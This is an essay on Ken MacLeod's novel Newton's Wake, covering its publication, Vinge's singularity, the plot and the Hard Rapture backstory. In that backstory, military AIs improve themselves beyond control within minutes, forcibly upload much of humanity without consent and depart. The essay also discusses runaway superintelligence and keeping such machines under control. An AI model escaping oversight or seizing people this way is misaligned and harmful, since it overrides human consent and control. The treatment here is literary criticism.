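# Ken MacLeod's Newton's Wake and the aftermath of the Hard Rapture

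## The novel, its author and the idea of a singularity

*Newton's Wake: A Space Opera* is a 2004 science fiction novel by the Scottish writer Ken MacLeod, set in the twenty-fourth century. Long before the story opens, at the start of a war between the United States and Europe, American military AIs made themselves far more intelligent than any human, copied much of humanity into computers by force, and left. The characters call this the Hard Rapture. The people who escaped it now live on planets scattered across the galaxy, where they quarrel over the machines that the AIs abandoned. A Glasgow crime family controls the wormhole gates found on many of those planets.

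Orbit published the book in Britain in March 2004 and Tor published it in the United States that June, according to Locus' *Novels*, a trade magazine's list of the year's notable titles. Publishers Weekly's *Newton's Wake*, an American trade review, gives the US date as 22 June. Hachette's *Newton's Wake*, the British publisher's page, lists a sale date of 6 January 2005, but that is for the paperback, which the critic David Langford recorded as a reissue on 9 December 2004 in his *Books Received, 2004*.

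### MacLeod before *Newton's Wake*

MacLeod, born in Stornoway in 1954, studied zoology at Glasgow, worked as a computer programmer and spent the 1970s and early 1980s as a Trotskyist activist. His novels draw on all of this. The first four, the Fall Revolution books, are *The Star Fraction* (1995), *The Stone Canal* (1996), *The Cassini Division* (1998) and *The Sky Road* (1999). They begin in a future Britain of warring factions and move on to New Mars, a distant planet reached through a wormhole, while posthuman "fast-folk" on Jupiter threaten everyone else. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction entry *MacLeod, Ken* ranks them among the genre's fullest dramatizations of political debate and notes that they often allow for more than one right answer.

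MacLeod himself was less open-minded about posthumans. He told Winter (2014), in *Turbulent Years Ahead*, that he had modelled the Outwarders of *The Cassini Division* on the Extropians, a real movement of technology enthusiasts. Some of them, he said, were quite blatant about wanting to become godlike beings who cared nothing for humanity. If such beings ever appeared, he thought people should "do unto them before they do unto us." So by 2004 he had been writing about dangerous superhuman minds for years.

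The Engines of Light trilogy followed: *Cosmonaut Keep* (2000), *Dark Light* (2001) and *Engine City* (2002). It was his first real space opera (adventure fiction on an interstellar scale), and he had planned it as a setting for any number of related stories. Giant squid navigated its starships. By the third book, he told Winter, the premise had begun to embarrass him, and he ended the series as conclusively as he could. He then wrote stand-alone novels, beginning with *Newton's Wake* and *Learning the World* (2005). He described this as "using and throwing away settings", though he did set a couple of later short stories in the world of *Learning the World*. He returned to series with the Corporation Wars books (2016–2017) and the Lightspeed trilogy (2021–2024).

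### What a singularity is

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function goes to infinity. In physics, it is the centre of a black hole, where the known laws stop giving answers. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, borrowed the word for something that might happen to history. Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list of his essays, describes a January 1983 column in *Omni* magazine as his first attempt at the subject in print.

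The idea got its first full treatment in fiction in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986). *The Technological Singularity* (Stephens 2015), a thesis on the subject, quotes the novel at length. A few people from the twenty-first century and after come out of suspended animation fifty million years later and find the Earth empty. Their theories about what killed everyone include ecological collapse, nuclear war and aliens, but one character thinks that nothing killed them. Progress had been speeding up for centuries, the character argues, and by about 2200 people could raise human intelligence itself, which is what progress depends on. Soon they could reach any goal that a person could coherently state. Fifty years after that they would still have had goals, but not ones that the survivors could understand. The character says it is absurd to call this an extinction and prefers the word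 Singularity, meaning a point "where extrapolation breaks down" and has to be replaced by new models that are beyond the survivors' intelligence.

Vinge (1993) turned the speech into an argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Once something more intelligent than a human drives progress, progress speeds up. Faster progress can produce a still more intelligent mind in less time than the last one took, and the process then repeats. Vinge compares this to evolution. Animals adapt about as quickly as natural selection lets them, whereas humans can try out a plan in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A superhuman mind would leave humans behind as humans left the animals behind, perhaps "in the blink of an eye."

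He names four routes to such a mind:

- Engineers build a computer that is awake and more intelligent than people.
- A large computer network, together with its users, wakes up as a single superhuman entity.
- The link between people and their computers becomes so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human brain.

Any one of these routes would be enough, which is one reason for his confidence. The first three depend largely on better hardware, and because hardware was improving steadily, he said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. *Newton's Wake* uses the first route, with weapons software in place of a laboratory project.

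Vinge acknowledged his forerunners. Stanislaw Ulam recalled that his colleague, the mathematician John von Neumann, had talked in the 1950s of an approaching "singularity" in history, but von Neumann seems to have had ordinary technical progress in mind. The British statistician I. J. Good came closer to Vinge's idea in 1965. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that outdid people at every such task could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good added that such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. Vinge thought Good had stopped short of the disturbing part, which was that such a machine would not be anyone's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

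Vinge did allow that the Singularity might never happen. If single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believed in 1992, then hardware was much further from matching the brain than it looked, and progress could stall before it got there. Stephens objects that Vinge treats the Singularity as a foregone conclusion while insisting that nobody can comprehend it. To Stephens, this makes it more a kind of story than a scientific claim. That seems a little unfair, since one can be sure that an event will happen without knowing what will follow. But the objection does describe the difficulty facing anyone who wants to write about the aftermath.

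### Writing about minds that nobody can understand

Vinge suspected that science fiction writers were the first to feel the difficulty. Those who tried to work out honestly what technology might do found "an opaque wall across the future." They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years ahead. Now it seemed to be due within decades, so even a story about trade between the planets of one solar system would have to be about posthumans.

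Vinge separates weak superhumanity, a mind like a human one that runs much faster, from strong superhumanity, a mind of a better kind. A novelist can fake the weak sort by spending a month working out what the character thinks of in a second. To illustrate the strong sort, Vinge asks whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of living as a dog. Presumably it would not, and extra time would not let a human author write a strongly superhuman character either.

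In *Newton's Wake*, a review of MacLeod's novel for a libertarian newsletter, Stoddard (2005) recalls that long before Vinge, the magazine editor John W. Campbell used to warn his writers against superhuman minds because no author could make one convincing. A whole society of them would be even harder to portray. If Vinge is right about what is coming, Stoddard observes, the old project of describing future societies realistically becomes impossible.

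In practice, writers worked around the singularity. *Marooned in Realtime* skips the event and has its characters dig through what is left. In the later *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge changed the laws of nature so that the possible level of intelligence depends on location in the galaxy. Superhuman Powers live in the outer regions, and humans can have adventures further in. Stephens regards both devices as admissions of defeat. Stoddard, who is more sympathetic, calls such stories the Avoided Singularity, meaning that the singularity either did not happen or happened comfortably offstage, and he counts *Newton's Wake* among them.

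MacLeod gets around this by putting the event centuries in the past and sending the AIs away. Their relics remain, and his characters understand them no better than the reader does. Early in the first chapter, the heroine, Lucinda Carlyle, stands inside a diamond structure the size of a mountain and discusses with an adviser how anyone could have brought so much carbon there. When the adviser objects that one of the methods would have been pointless, she replies, "Since when has that ever ruled out anything they did?" The joke also frees MacLeod from ever having a character explain what a posthuman wants.

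### The people who are left

The superhuman minds are gone, so the novel's politics is between groups of humans, four of which matter at the start. Reviewers agree on the outline of these groups but disagree on the details, perhaps because MacLeod portrays them as broad comedy.

The Carlyles were gangsters in Glasgow before the Hard Rapture. They now control the skein, the network of wormhole gates between planets. *Macleod's Wake* (coalescent, 2004), a blog post with one of the clearest summaries of the book, describes the trade that passes through the skein as the vaguely legitimate part of their living. They also go armed into relics to bring out usable technology, which they call combat archaeology.

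The name America Offline, or AO, is a pun on the internet company America Online. The forum reviewer Vertigo, in *Newton's Wake by Ken MacLeod*, explains that its people are American farmers who survived the Hard Rapture largely because they had so little connection to any network. They still prefer farming to technology.

The Knights of Enlightenment study posthuman technology but are wary of it. coalescent calls them vaguely Buddhist. Wright's *Ken McLeod, Newton's Wake* describes them as a Japanese consortium, and Vertigo describes them as Indian and Japanese martial artists.

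The DK are communists, and Publishers Weekly reports that they strip-mine planets. It is unclear what the letters stand for. Wright suggests "Demokratische KommunisteBund (or something akin to that)" and says that the members are mainly North Koreans. The Cloggie booklog's review of *Newton's Wake* (2004) reads the initials as Democratic Korea. According to Kara.Reviews' *Review of Newton's Wake*, Lucinda does not know either, which suggests that MacLeod meant to leave the question open. In the opening chapter, she sees a sickle on the side of an aircraft and takes it for part of the DK logo, which fits a communist movement but does not settle what the initials mean.

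### The plot in outline

The novel opens with Lucinda leading a team of ten through a gate onto a planet that is new to the Carlyles. The American publisher's blurb, reprinted on BingeBooks' *Newton's Wake* page, calls her "head of an ambitious clan of galactic entrepreneurs" and credits her with taking control of the skein. But in the sample chapter on the same page, she is a junior member of the family with a lot to prove. The expedition is "her first big job for the firm", one that she fought hard to get, and she suspects that her great-great-grandmother is on the team to watch her and take over if she falters.

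Someone has already settled the planet, and a kilometre-high diamond relic stands on a moor near the gate. Lucinda walks in alone, brings an instrument too close to one of the objects inside, and wakes it up. Machines begin to assemble themselves around her. She gets out and the team shoots its way clear, but the relic has already sent out a powerful signal. The furious locals then arrive by air, and their leader tells her that she has woken war machines. She takes him hostage to get her people back to the gate. They all get through except Lucinda, who ends up under the skids of an aircar.

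In the conversation that follows, Lucinda's captor, General Jacques Armand, turns out never to have heard of the Carlyles or America Offline, names she assumes everyone knows. He calls the planet Eurydice. His people had thought that aliens made the relic and that the stone henge around the gate was part of a boundary marker. Nobody had set foot inside that boundary for a century.

The rest of the story here comes from reviewers' summaries. After the Hard Rapture, the survivors split into two parties. The Returners wanted to retake Earth and restore the dead whose minds the AIs had copied into computers. The Reformers, whom their opponents called Runners, wanted to get away, and they escaped. The Carlyles, whose ancestors stayed and suffered, dislike those who fled. According to coalescent, Eurydice is the Reformers' lost colony, and some resurrected Returners live there too. In Wright's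 account, the founders were scientists who scanned millions of people into digital storage and fled in a ship that a posthuman AI had infected. The ship carried them faster than light, but the Cloggie booklog adds that the colonists believed they had travelled slower than light, and so thought they were living tens of thousands of years later than they were. That mistake may help to explain why they thought they were the last of humanity.

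Lucinda gets home to an angry family. To make amends, she goes on a mission that she does not expect to survive. Kara.Reviews reports that she dies on it and returns in a new body, from a stored copy of her memories. Meanwhile, the other powers have learned of Eurydice and arrive to compete for it. The Knights of Enlightenment then discover that the relic on the moor began as the colonists' ship, which crashed there, and that it is the focal point of the skein. Whoever holds Eurydice may therefore have some control over the gates, which are by far the Carlyles' most important business. The outcome of the struggle is harder to state. Kara.Reviews, who calls herself a careful reader, followed the story easily until the last few chapters, then lost track of who was where and on which side.

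## How the Hard Rapture happens

MacLeod mentions the Hard Rapture, the singularity in *Newton's Wake*, only once in the opening chapter and doesn't explain it there. The details come from reviewers, who do not always agree.

### The order of events

Put together, the reviews give this sequence:

1. The United States and Europe go to war.
2. In the first minutes, AIs on the American side begin to improve themselves. coalescent calls them weak AIs, a term for programs that do a limited job and have no general intelligence. They end up godlike.
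3. The AIs upload people without asking. According to Kara.Reviews, they take a vast percentage of the Earth's population. The reviewer Markus (2012), in *Ken MacLeod – Newton's Wake*, specifies the machines' operators, the scientists and most of the "wired" world.
4. Many of the people whom the AIs do not upload die, and the Earth's biosphere changes.
5. The AIs leave, and the survivors argue about whether to stay.

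The AIs presumably got out of control within minutes, but the Hard Rapture as a whole must have taken longer. Markus describes the founders of Eurydice as people who ran when it began, and they had time to get a starship away with millions of stored minds on board.

In Tor's blurb, the AIs' evolution sets off a war, whereas in the Publishers Weekly review, the AI runs amok during a war between America and Europe. Both could be true if the war in the blurb is the AIs' attack on everyone else. But the blurb also wrongly describes Lucinda as the head of her family, so the reviewers are probably more reliable.

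The two accounts also differ about the ending. In coalescent's summary, the AIs vanish into the "quantum weave" of the universe. In Kara.Reviews' summary, they turn themselves into faster-than-light starships and fly off. Kara.Reviews also mentions a speculation in the novel that an advanced enough AI could install itself at the quantum level and more or less run the universe from there, as a "quantum angel". Perhaps some AIs became starships and others entered the quantum weave, or they became starships first.

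The best available date for the Hard Rapture seems to be the 2040s, though it rests on Markus's memory of one remark. He recalls that somebody in the book mentions that decade. Other accounts are vaguer. Publishers Weekly puts the war centuries before the twenty-fourth century, and coalescent puts it in the not-too-distant future. A date in the late twentieth century also circulates, but it is hard to reconcile with the resurrected folk singers Markus lists among the book's attractions, because they come from the twenty-first century and could not have been stored before they lived.

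### Why "Rapture", and why "hard"

Many evangelical Protestants, especially in the United States, expect a Rapture in which Christ takes the faithful up to heaven and leaves everyone else on Earth to face the disasters of the last days. MacLeod's version also removes a great many people at once and leaves the others among the ruins. But believers hope to be taken and have spent their lives preparing for it, while the AIs seize whoever is on the network, whatever their beliefs. The farmers of America Offline stay behind because they were barely connected. This may be a joke, since rural America is where one would expect to find people waiting for the Rapture.

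"Hard" here means painful, whereas "Rapture" alone would suggest something to look forward to. The word may also echo "hard takeoff", a term in discussions of AI for a jump to superintelligence too fast for anyone to react to.

MacLeod had made fun of the singularity in religious terms before. In *The Cassini Division* (1998), the heroine, Ellen May Ngwethu, mocks people who want to become posthuman by calling that goal "the Rapture for nerds". *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds* (Shalizi, 1999), an early review, already used the phrase as a synonym for the singularity. Later writers credited MacLeod with inventing it. The critic Pawel Frelik writes in the Los Angeles Review of Books that MacLeod used it first and meant it dismissively.

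MacLeod denies having coined the phrase. His friend Charles Stross used a variant of it as the title of a novel, *The Rapture of the Nerds*, written with Cory Doctorow. In an online discussion of that novel, *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, 2012), Stross said that MacLeod had said he got the phrase elsewhere, but Stross could not remember where. So *The Cassini Division* made the joke famous, but somebody else seems to have come up with it first.

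The comparison is more than an insult. Hughes argues in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* that the wish to transform human beings radically is very old, and that before the Enlightenment people could express it only through religion, magical medicine and spiritual practices. The joke also rather backfires on Ellen because, as Sullivan (2005) points out in *Which Singularity Don't You Want?*, the nerds in *The Cassini Division* were right. They got their Rapture and were still conscious afterwards. In *Newton's Wake*, the Rapture also happens to people who never wanted it.

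### The Outwarders and the people behind them

The posthumans of *The Cassini Division*, called Outwarders, show how MacLeod imagined runaway minds six years before *Newton's Wake*. *MacLeod's Cassini Division* (Hanson, 2000) summarizes their history. When Earth was in trouble, the people living in space split into a faction that wanted to help and a faction, the Outwarders, that wanted to conquer the universe. The Outwarders grabbed resources, killed many of the others and uploaded more of them as slaves. They took apart a moon of Jupiter, made millions of uploaded copies to do the dirty work, turned themselves into huge creatures equivalent to a million minds, and built a wormhole. Then they got lost in virtual reality. Viruses broadcast from Jupiter wrecked every computer on Earth, and people went back to mechanical ones.

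The Cassini Division is the force that guards against the post-humans. In a passage that Van Sickle (2000) quotes, Ellen says it was "there to kick post-human ass" and that she is still proud of it. She starts out believing that uploads have no inner life, but finds that they do when she spends some time as one. The Division still wipes out all life on Jupiter after viruses from there take over a group of ships. Lias (2000), replying to Hanson, notes that Ellen comes to accept that this amounts to genocide, yet neither stops nor mourns.

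Hanson, an economist, posted his summary to the email list of the Extropians, on whom MacLeod had modelled the Outwarders. He noticed the resemblance and wrote, "People like us are clearly the bad guys in the book". The Extropians were a largely Californian movement of the late 1980s and 1990s whose members hoped technology would soon free them from ageing, death and the limits of the human brain. The Observer's *The Tommorow People* (1995) reported that their magazine covered the physics of immortality, time travel and journeys through wormholes, and named Hanson as their chief thinker. Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec telling his fellow Extropians that machines could carry on cultural evolution without people, at which point "our DNA will find itself out of a job". Moravec doesn't sound worried about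 this, and views like his seem to be where MacLeod got the idea that some Extropians would not miss humanity much.

Hanson did not dispute the portrait. He thought MacLeod was accusing the Extropians of selfishness, and he granted that outsiders often found them selfish and unsophisticated, but he denied that it mattered. He argued that large social forces drive most change and that broad coalitions control any organisation big enough to have real power, so a few nerds taking over the world with something from an obscure laboratory is just fantasy. This reply to *The Cassini Division* does not apply to *Newton's Wake*, where the trouble starts inside the American armed forces, which are among the largest and most powerful organisations in the world.

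### What MacLeod himself thinks

Ellen's views may not be MacLeod's. Her society lives by a creed called the true knowledge, which holds that life is aggression, might makes right, and nothing matters except what matters to you, as Shalizi explains in another piece, The Bactra Review's *The Cassini Division*. The science fiction writer and critic Broderick (2000) objected to Hanson that nobody could tell what MacLeod thought from one novel, assuming he had only one perspective. Lias reported in the same exchange that MacLeod had publicly said his only intended moral was that posthumans should finish upgrading themselves before they turn aggressive.

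MacLeod was blunter in 2014, when he recommended to Winter that humanity strike first at uncaring godlike beings. When Winter mentioned that some critics say *The Cassini Division* excuses genocide, MacLeod answered that the word was "at best unhelpful". He compared a first strike instead to the total war of General Sherman, who laid waste to Georgia in the American Civil War, and "Bomber" Harris, who directed the British bombing of German cities. He may have conceded more than he meant to with this comparison, since those cities were full of civilians. His policy covers only posthumans who do not care about people, and he did not say how anyone would tell which ones do.

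In *Newton's Wake* the advice would have been useless, because the AIs of the Hard Rapture go from weapons software to gods in minutes and are gone before anyone could plan a counterattack. Ellen's side, however, can strike first because its enemy has been in Jupiter for a long time. Sullivan explains that the original Outwarders had gone mad, and that the saner descendants who replaced them may have been short of resources. Lias found this galling, since MacLeod keeps describing these minds as godlike and then has them lose through incompetence.

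### What the story assumes about AI

In the novel's backstory, runaway AI begins in the military and takes minutes, and nobody can stop it. The AIs do not care whether people consent, and they leave instead of ruling. Going by the reviews, MacLeod gives reasons for some of these five claims about runaway AI and assumes the rest.

The military origin is the easiest part to defend. A country at war has a strong motive to let its weapons software act without waiting for permission, and little time to check how the software is changing. Markus calls the idea "scarily likely". But the war doesn't explain why a program for directing weapons could rewrite itself, and no reviewer reports an explanation.

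Vinge's argument that each improvement brings the next one sooner is a reason to expect acceleration, but not a takeoff within minutes. Sullivan objects that a more intelligent mind is probably also more complicated, so it may need all its extra intelligence just to improve itself by the same amount again. Progress would then be steady instead of explosive. An AI that has rewritten its own code also still has to scan the brains of a large part of humanity, and writers usually rely on extremely advanced nanotechnology (machines built molecule by molecule) to explain how. Sullivan calls this sort of story the "Technorapture", in which everything takes off within hours and ends with a mass upload and perhaps a disappearance from the physical universe. He thinks readers are entitled to doubt it. The Hard Rapture is slightly milder, because some people escape.

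If the Hard Rapture happened as fast as described, it mostly follows that nobody had a chance to intervene. Officers in the first minutes of a war would have had no time to notice that their own weapons were the bigger threat. America Offline is an important exception because staying off the networks turned out to be a defence, but only because its people had done so before the war, for other reasons.

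MacLeod seems to give no reason for the forced uploading in *Newton's Wake*. Reviewers mention nothing like the recognizably human motive of the Outwarders, who uploaded people because they wanted slaves. Humans in the book also disregard consent. In the sample chapter at BingeBooks, Lucinda keeps her adviser, an uploaded Israeli computer scientist, locked in the circuits of her suit, and he persistently tries to get out.

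The AIs' departure looks like pure assumption, and it is the assumption MacLeod most needs, since there could be no quarrelling clans if the AIs had stayed to govern. Markus says the machines appear to have lost interest in dominating humanity, or in humanity altogether. That describes what they did but doesn't explain it, and it is a little strange that they went to the trouble of taking so many people first. If the quantum angels are real, the AIs may not really have left, and might be in charge of everything at a level where nobody notices.

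### Is the missing motive a gap?

Nobody in the reviewers' accounts can say why the AIs wanted any of this. One defence of leaving their motives unexplained is that humans shouldn't be able to understand them. Finney (1998), in *Singularity*, a post to the Extropians' list, gives the usual analogy: if posthumans are to people as people are to insects, then a human has no more hope of understanding them than an insect has of understanding human society. On this view, a novel that explained the AIs' motives would have made the AIs too limited.

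Sullivan answers that people often confuse being unable to predict something with being unable to understand it. Given time, people might well be able to make sense of a posthuman world, even though they could never have designed it or kept up with it. He also finds the comparison with dogs weak, because dogs do not really understand anything in that sense, including other dogs, whereas humans can reason about almost any subject. If he is right, several centuries of living among the relics should have given MacLeod's characters at least a theory.

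The defence also covers only the end of the process. In the first minute of the war, the AIs were still limited, comprehensible programs that American engineers had built for a purpose. A weapon built to win has an obvious reason to become better at winning, but it is harder to explain how software with that job came to want people's minds. There must have been a stage in between that a human could have followed. If MacLeod describes that stage, no reviewer mentions it. Kara.Reviews wanted much more about the consequences of the Hard Rapture, and complains that he turns the war machines it left behind into faceless killer robots.

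## What the AIs left behind: relics, gates and uploaded people

The war machines first appear in the opening chapter, when Lucinda Carlyle accidentally wakes some of them while looking for technology to steal. SFBook's *Newton's Wake* (2004), an early review, explains that combat archaeology, or searching the AIs' ruins for technology, is easier than doing research because the AIs invented just about every device imaginable on their way to becoming incomprehensible. The ruins tend to fight back, however, because the AIs began as weapons and took a while to realise that their old orders no longer mattered. Elentarri, a Goodreads reader, gave up a third of the way through, partly over the fair complaint that the combat archaeologist does no archaeology.

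### Inside the diamond relic

Lucinda plans for the team to learn what it can from the settlers' broadcasts, check the relic for dangers and useful technology, and leave before sunset. The team will neither hide from the settlers nor confront them.

The team keep their helmets on until their suits have dealt with the local microbes and passed on immunity. Lucinda scans the relic from outside with radar, sonar and everything else she has, which takes about a minute and produces data no individual human could understand. The data may be dangerous, since a superintelligence could presumably shape an echo to attack whatever reads it. Isaac Shlaim, the uploaded computer scientist in her suit, asks for direct access to the sensors. Lucinda needs his help but knows he will use any opening to escape, so she seals a copy of him in a firewalled box with the data to fight whatever is in there.

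This is rather good computer security, since nothing harmful gets out of the box. But Shlaim can report only that he has found no signals. That shows the relic isn't transmitting, but it doesn't rule out dormant machinery, and the relic turns out to be full of it.

She goes in alone, with the others covering her from outside. The interior looks like a frosty forest made of diamond, with metal objects among the trees and a cone of copper and steel a hundred metres high in the middle. One of the small metal objects is slightly warmer than its surroundings, so she knows something inside it is running. She reaches towards it with an instrument. Shlaim tells her not to touch it, and she says she is only taking a reading. He is still objecting when the surface fizzes and a jolt throws her arm back. The metal melts and sends tendrils to the nearest trees, whose branches rearrange themselves into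 legs and arms. Within seconds a spider-like machine is scanning her through lenses, and other machines are assembling themselves all around.

Shlaim now recommends shooting, because he thinks there is nothing left to lose. Lucinda's bullets knock the first machine back but have no other effect on it. They work on some of the others, but only while the diamond shells are still closing around the metal cores. Outside, the team's heavy weapons fail to scratch the walls. One damaged machine comes to the entrance, burns a line across the ground just in front of the team with a laser, and stops. Lucinda takes this as a warning and withdraws. She plans to return with a search engine, which Wright explains is a giant armoured tank used in this future for robbing relics.

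During the fight, a blast of noise comes through the radios and shorts something in every helmet. Shlaim later identifies it as a signal and says he hasn't analysed it. Lucinda snaps that he had better not have recorded it either. Refusing to keep an unreadable message is as sensible as using the firewalled box, but the signal could also reach others outside the team. Rawdon (2006), in *Ken MacLeod*, a page of reviews of the novels, reports that the relic secretly infects a mining ship carrying nanotechnology elsewhere in the system. Lucinda's precautions don't prevent this because she designed them to protect the Carlyles.

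The settlers had their own precaution. They outlawed entry to the area, watched it continuously and kept everyone out for a century. This worked much better than anything the Carlyles tried, and it failed only because the settlers did not know that one of the stone henges was a gate. General Armand's anger is easy to understand. He tells Lucinda that she has woken war machines and that the signal went off like the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear bomb, which he calls the least of the damage. She answers that if he lets her go, she will be back in an hour to crush the machines. She may well be able to, but she is asking him to risk his planet by trusting people he has never heard of.

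### Who takes the risk and who pays

Lucinda keeps walking partly because she hopes to find something that will make her family fabulously rich, but MacLeod says that this alone would not be enough. The Carlyles also lead from the front, as they have since the days when the worst they faced was a knifing in a Glasgow alley. Her knees tremble as she approaches the relic, more from fear of botching her first big job than from fear of what the relic might do to her.

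She also suffers only part of the harm. During the retreat her team shoots down several aircars, and when Armand asks about the injured, she tells him, "Your problem". The Carlyles would have kept anything valuable they found in the relic, but the Eurydiceans are left with the war machines. This would be a problem even if humans could understand the relic. Lucinda knows it is dangerous, and a mining company that planned to leave after a day would face much the same temptation.

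It is less clear where the war machines came from. According to Hachette, Eurydice had its own war machines, which left traces in the rocks, and some still guard the relic. That fits the settlers' belief that aliens built the relic, but it turns out to have begun as the settlers' own ship. The machines may be older than the ship, or the ship may have made them after it crashed.

### The gates and the thrown stone

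While Lucinda lies pinned under an aircar, Armand and one of his men test the gate. Armand throws a stone between the uprights and it disappears. The other man throws one from the far side, and it flies straight through and lands at Armand's feet. Armand throws it back and it disappears. They repeat this several times.

Armand asks whether the gate has only one side, like a Möbius strip. Lucinda says it has two and both work, but a stone thrown from the far side would come out of the wormhole before it went in. That would put the effect before the cause, so the stone does not enter. When Armand asks how the gate knows, she smiles and calls it a good question.

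A wormhole is a tunnel between two distant places. Lucinda calls this one a Visser-Kar wormhole, apparently after two real physicists. The main obstacle to building one is that a tunnel wide enough to travel through would collapse unless exotic matter held it open. Exotic matter has negative energy, meaning roughly that its gravity repels. *Traversable wormholes with arbitrarily small energy condition violations* (Visser, Kar and Dadhich, 2003), published about a year before the novel, showed that with the right shape of wormhole, the total amount needed could be as small as one likes. The paper gives no instructions for building a wormhole, and nobody in the novel seems to have any.

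The causality problem is also real physics. Suppose one mouth of a wormhole moves at high speed relative to the other. Under special relativity, less time passes at the moving mouth. Hawking pointed out in *Chronology protection conjecture* (1992) that the difference can eventually grow large enough for a traveller to come out of one mouth before entering the other. The same problem arises without wormholes. Anyone who can travel from A to B faster than light, and then return faster than light at a suitably different velocity, can get back before they left. A galaxy with many gates and faster-than-light ships should therefore have many time machines too.

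The chronology protection conjecture is Hawking's proposal that the laws of physics prevent closed timelike curves, which are routes through space and time that lead back into the traveller's own past. He argued that quantum effects would make the energy along such a route enormous just before it could form, and stop it from forming.

Nobody has proved the chronology protection conjecture. Visser (2002), in *The quantum physics of chronology protection*, surveyed it alongside other possibilities, and *Metric–affine gravity with dynamical chronology protection* (2026) still treats it as an open question. According to Kara.Reviews, Lucinda constantly appeals to it in the novel to explain how the ships and gates can exist. Stepney (2009), in *Books*, a page of short reviews, calls the explanation great, but Markus wonders whether faster-than-light travel and protection against causality violations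 can coexist.

Markus has a point. On Hawking's account, a wormhole about to become a time machine would be impossible to travel through. MacLeod's gate is much more selective, since it stays open to one man's stones while the other man's miss the wormhole, as if something were checking each stone. The novel's quantum angels might be doing this, if they really do run the universe. Hawking joked that there seemed to be a "chronology protection agency" keeping the universe "safe for historians", and in *Newton's Wake* the angels might be that agency. But no reviewer reports that MacLeod connects the angels with the gates, and Lucinda does not offer them as an answer to Armand.

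The Carlyles charge for passage through the skein but have no complete map of it, and Lucinda is delighted to learn that it reaches as far as the Sagittarius Arm. Reviewers disagree about where it came from. Rawdon and coalescent call its origin unknown or obscure, while Wright and the Cloggie booklog say that the AIs left it behind, as does Tor's blurb. Tomislav, another Goodreads reviewer, notes that the Carlyles' monopoly is limited because the other powers have their own faster-than-light ships and can "fittle" (from FTL) when they don't want to pay.

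### Isaac Shlaim

The AIs also left people behind, or at least recordings of them. Stoddard says the Carlyles trade in digital records of human personalities, which he calls a disturbing sort of merchandise. One such record, Shlaim, is a piece of Lucinda's equipment centuries after the Hard Rapture. He has written a book about what has happened to him since then, but she will not let him publish it. She also decides what he can see and chooses his face, a caricature on her helmet display that she changes whenever it reminds her too uncomfortably that he used to be human.

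Lucinda must think Shlaim is more than a program, because otherwise she would have no discomfort to avoid. MacLeod makes him a victim, but a smug and sarcastic one who enjoys knowing more than she does and stays irritatingly calm while the machines decide whether to attack. But his cheerfulness sounds forced, and he keeps trying to get out.

Shlaim gets out because Lucinda is captured. To free herself from under the aircar, she has to squirm out of her suit and leave it there, presumably with him still in it. Rawdon reports that the Eurydiceans then resurrect him.

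### Returners and Reformers

Shlaim is one upload, and the Hard Rapture took a large part of humanity. The survivors split over what they owed to the rest. Speculative Dispatches' *Review: Newton's Wake by Ken Macleod* (2007) describes the Eurydiceans as survivors of a conflict with the Returners, who wanted to reclaim Earth and "liberate" the victims. Reviewers report what each party wanted but not how it argued, so the argument has to be worked out from the rest of the story. The Returners' case seems to need three claims:

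1. The people whom the AIs uploaded are still people.
2. Someone could get them back.
3. The duty to get them back outweighs the danger of returning to Earth.

A Reformer could reject any of these.

Ellen, in *The Cassini Division*, rejects the first. In Rawdon's summary, she thinks a recorded mind is neither the same person nor human. The Reformers can't easily argue this because, by Wright's account, the settlers of Eurydice travelled there as stored minds and got their bodies back on arrival. If being stored ends a person, those settlers all died on the way. A Reformer would do better to distinguish between a mind kept in a file and one that an AI has absorbed. Tomislav says the AIs' victims became integrated into the singularity. Someone who has been part of a godlike mind, even briefly, may no longer be the person their family remembers, and may not want to come back.

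It is hard to judge whether anyone could recover the uploaded people. Resurrection is routine in the book. Phil, on Goodreads, says that someone with a backup can have a new body in a week or so, and another Goodreads reader, Andrew, complains that reviving two folk singers takes only a tank, some water and two sacks of dried human. But the technicians need a recording. Some of the uploaded minds may still be in machines on Earth, and others may have left with the AIs. Phil mentions an attempt late in the book to restore more of the Hard Rapture's victims, so someone in the story apparently thinks it is possible. He also says that some of the characters already revived came from partial memories, which suggests that a rescue might bring back only part of a person.

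The danger was also real. The Cloggie booklog says that the war machines were still ravaging Earth when the Reformers fled. The Reformers could argue that leaving kept a later rescue possible, because if the survivors had died in a rescue attempt, nobody would have been left to make another. Lucinda's visit to the relic supports their case, since she wakes a roomful of war machines by holding out an instrument. But the Reformers did not escape the danger, because the ship they fled in, which became the relic on the moor, had a posthuman AI on board.

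The dispute probably depends on whether rescue was possible. Leaving behind an enormous number of people whom someone could have revived is hard to excuse, even if the rescue carried great risk. But if rescue was impossible, the Returners were asking the last free people to die for nothing. The Eurydiceans can later revive the dead and mostly choose not to, which suggests that feasibility was not their only worry. Dirk Grobbelaar, also on Goodreads, quotes the novel's remark that "Resurrections had to be sponsored". The novel explains that bringing someone back is a big responsibility, which is one reason it rarely happens.

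At Boundary's Edge's *Book Review Newton's Wake by Ken MacLeod* (2026) finds MacLeod equally sympathetic and scornful towards all sides. By the time of the story, according to coalescent, a Eurydicean playwright is working on an opera about the quarrel called *Rebels and Returners*.

### Does Lucinda survive her own death?

Lucinda's death is a simpler case, because no AI absorbs her. She is killed on the mission she undertakes to make amends, and her family puts her backup into a new body. The woman who wakes up has Lucinda's memories and temper, and everyone treats her as Lucinda. One could reasonably say that she has survived and lost only her memories from after the backup.

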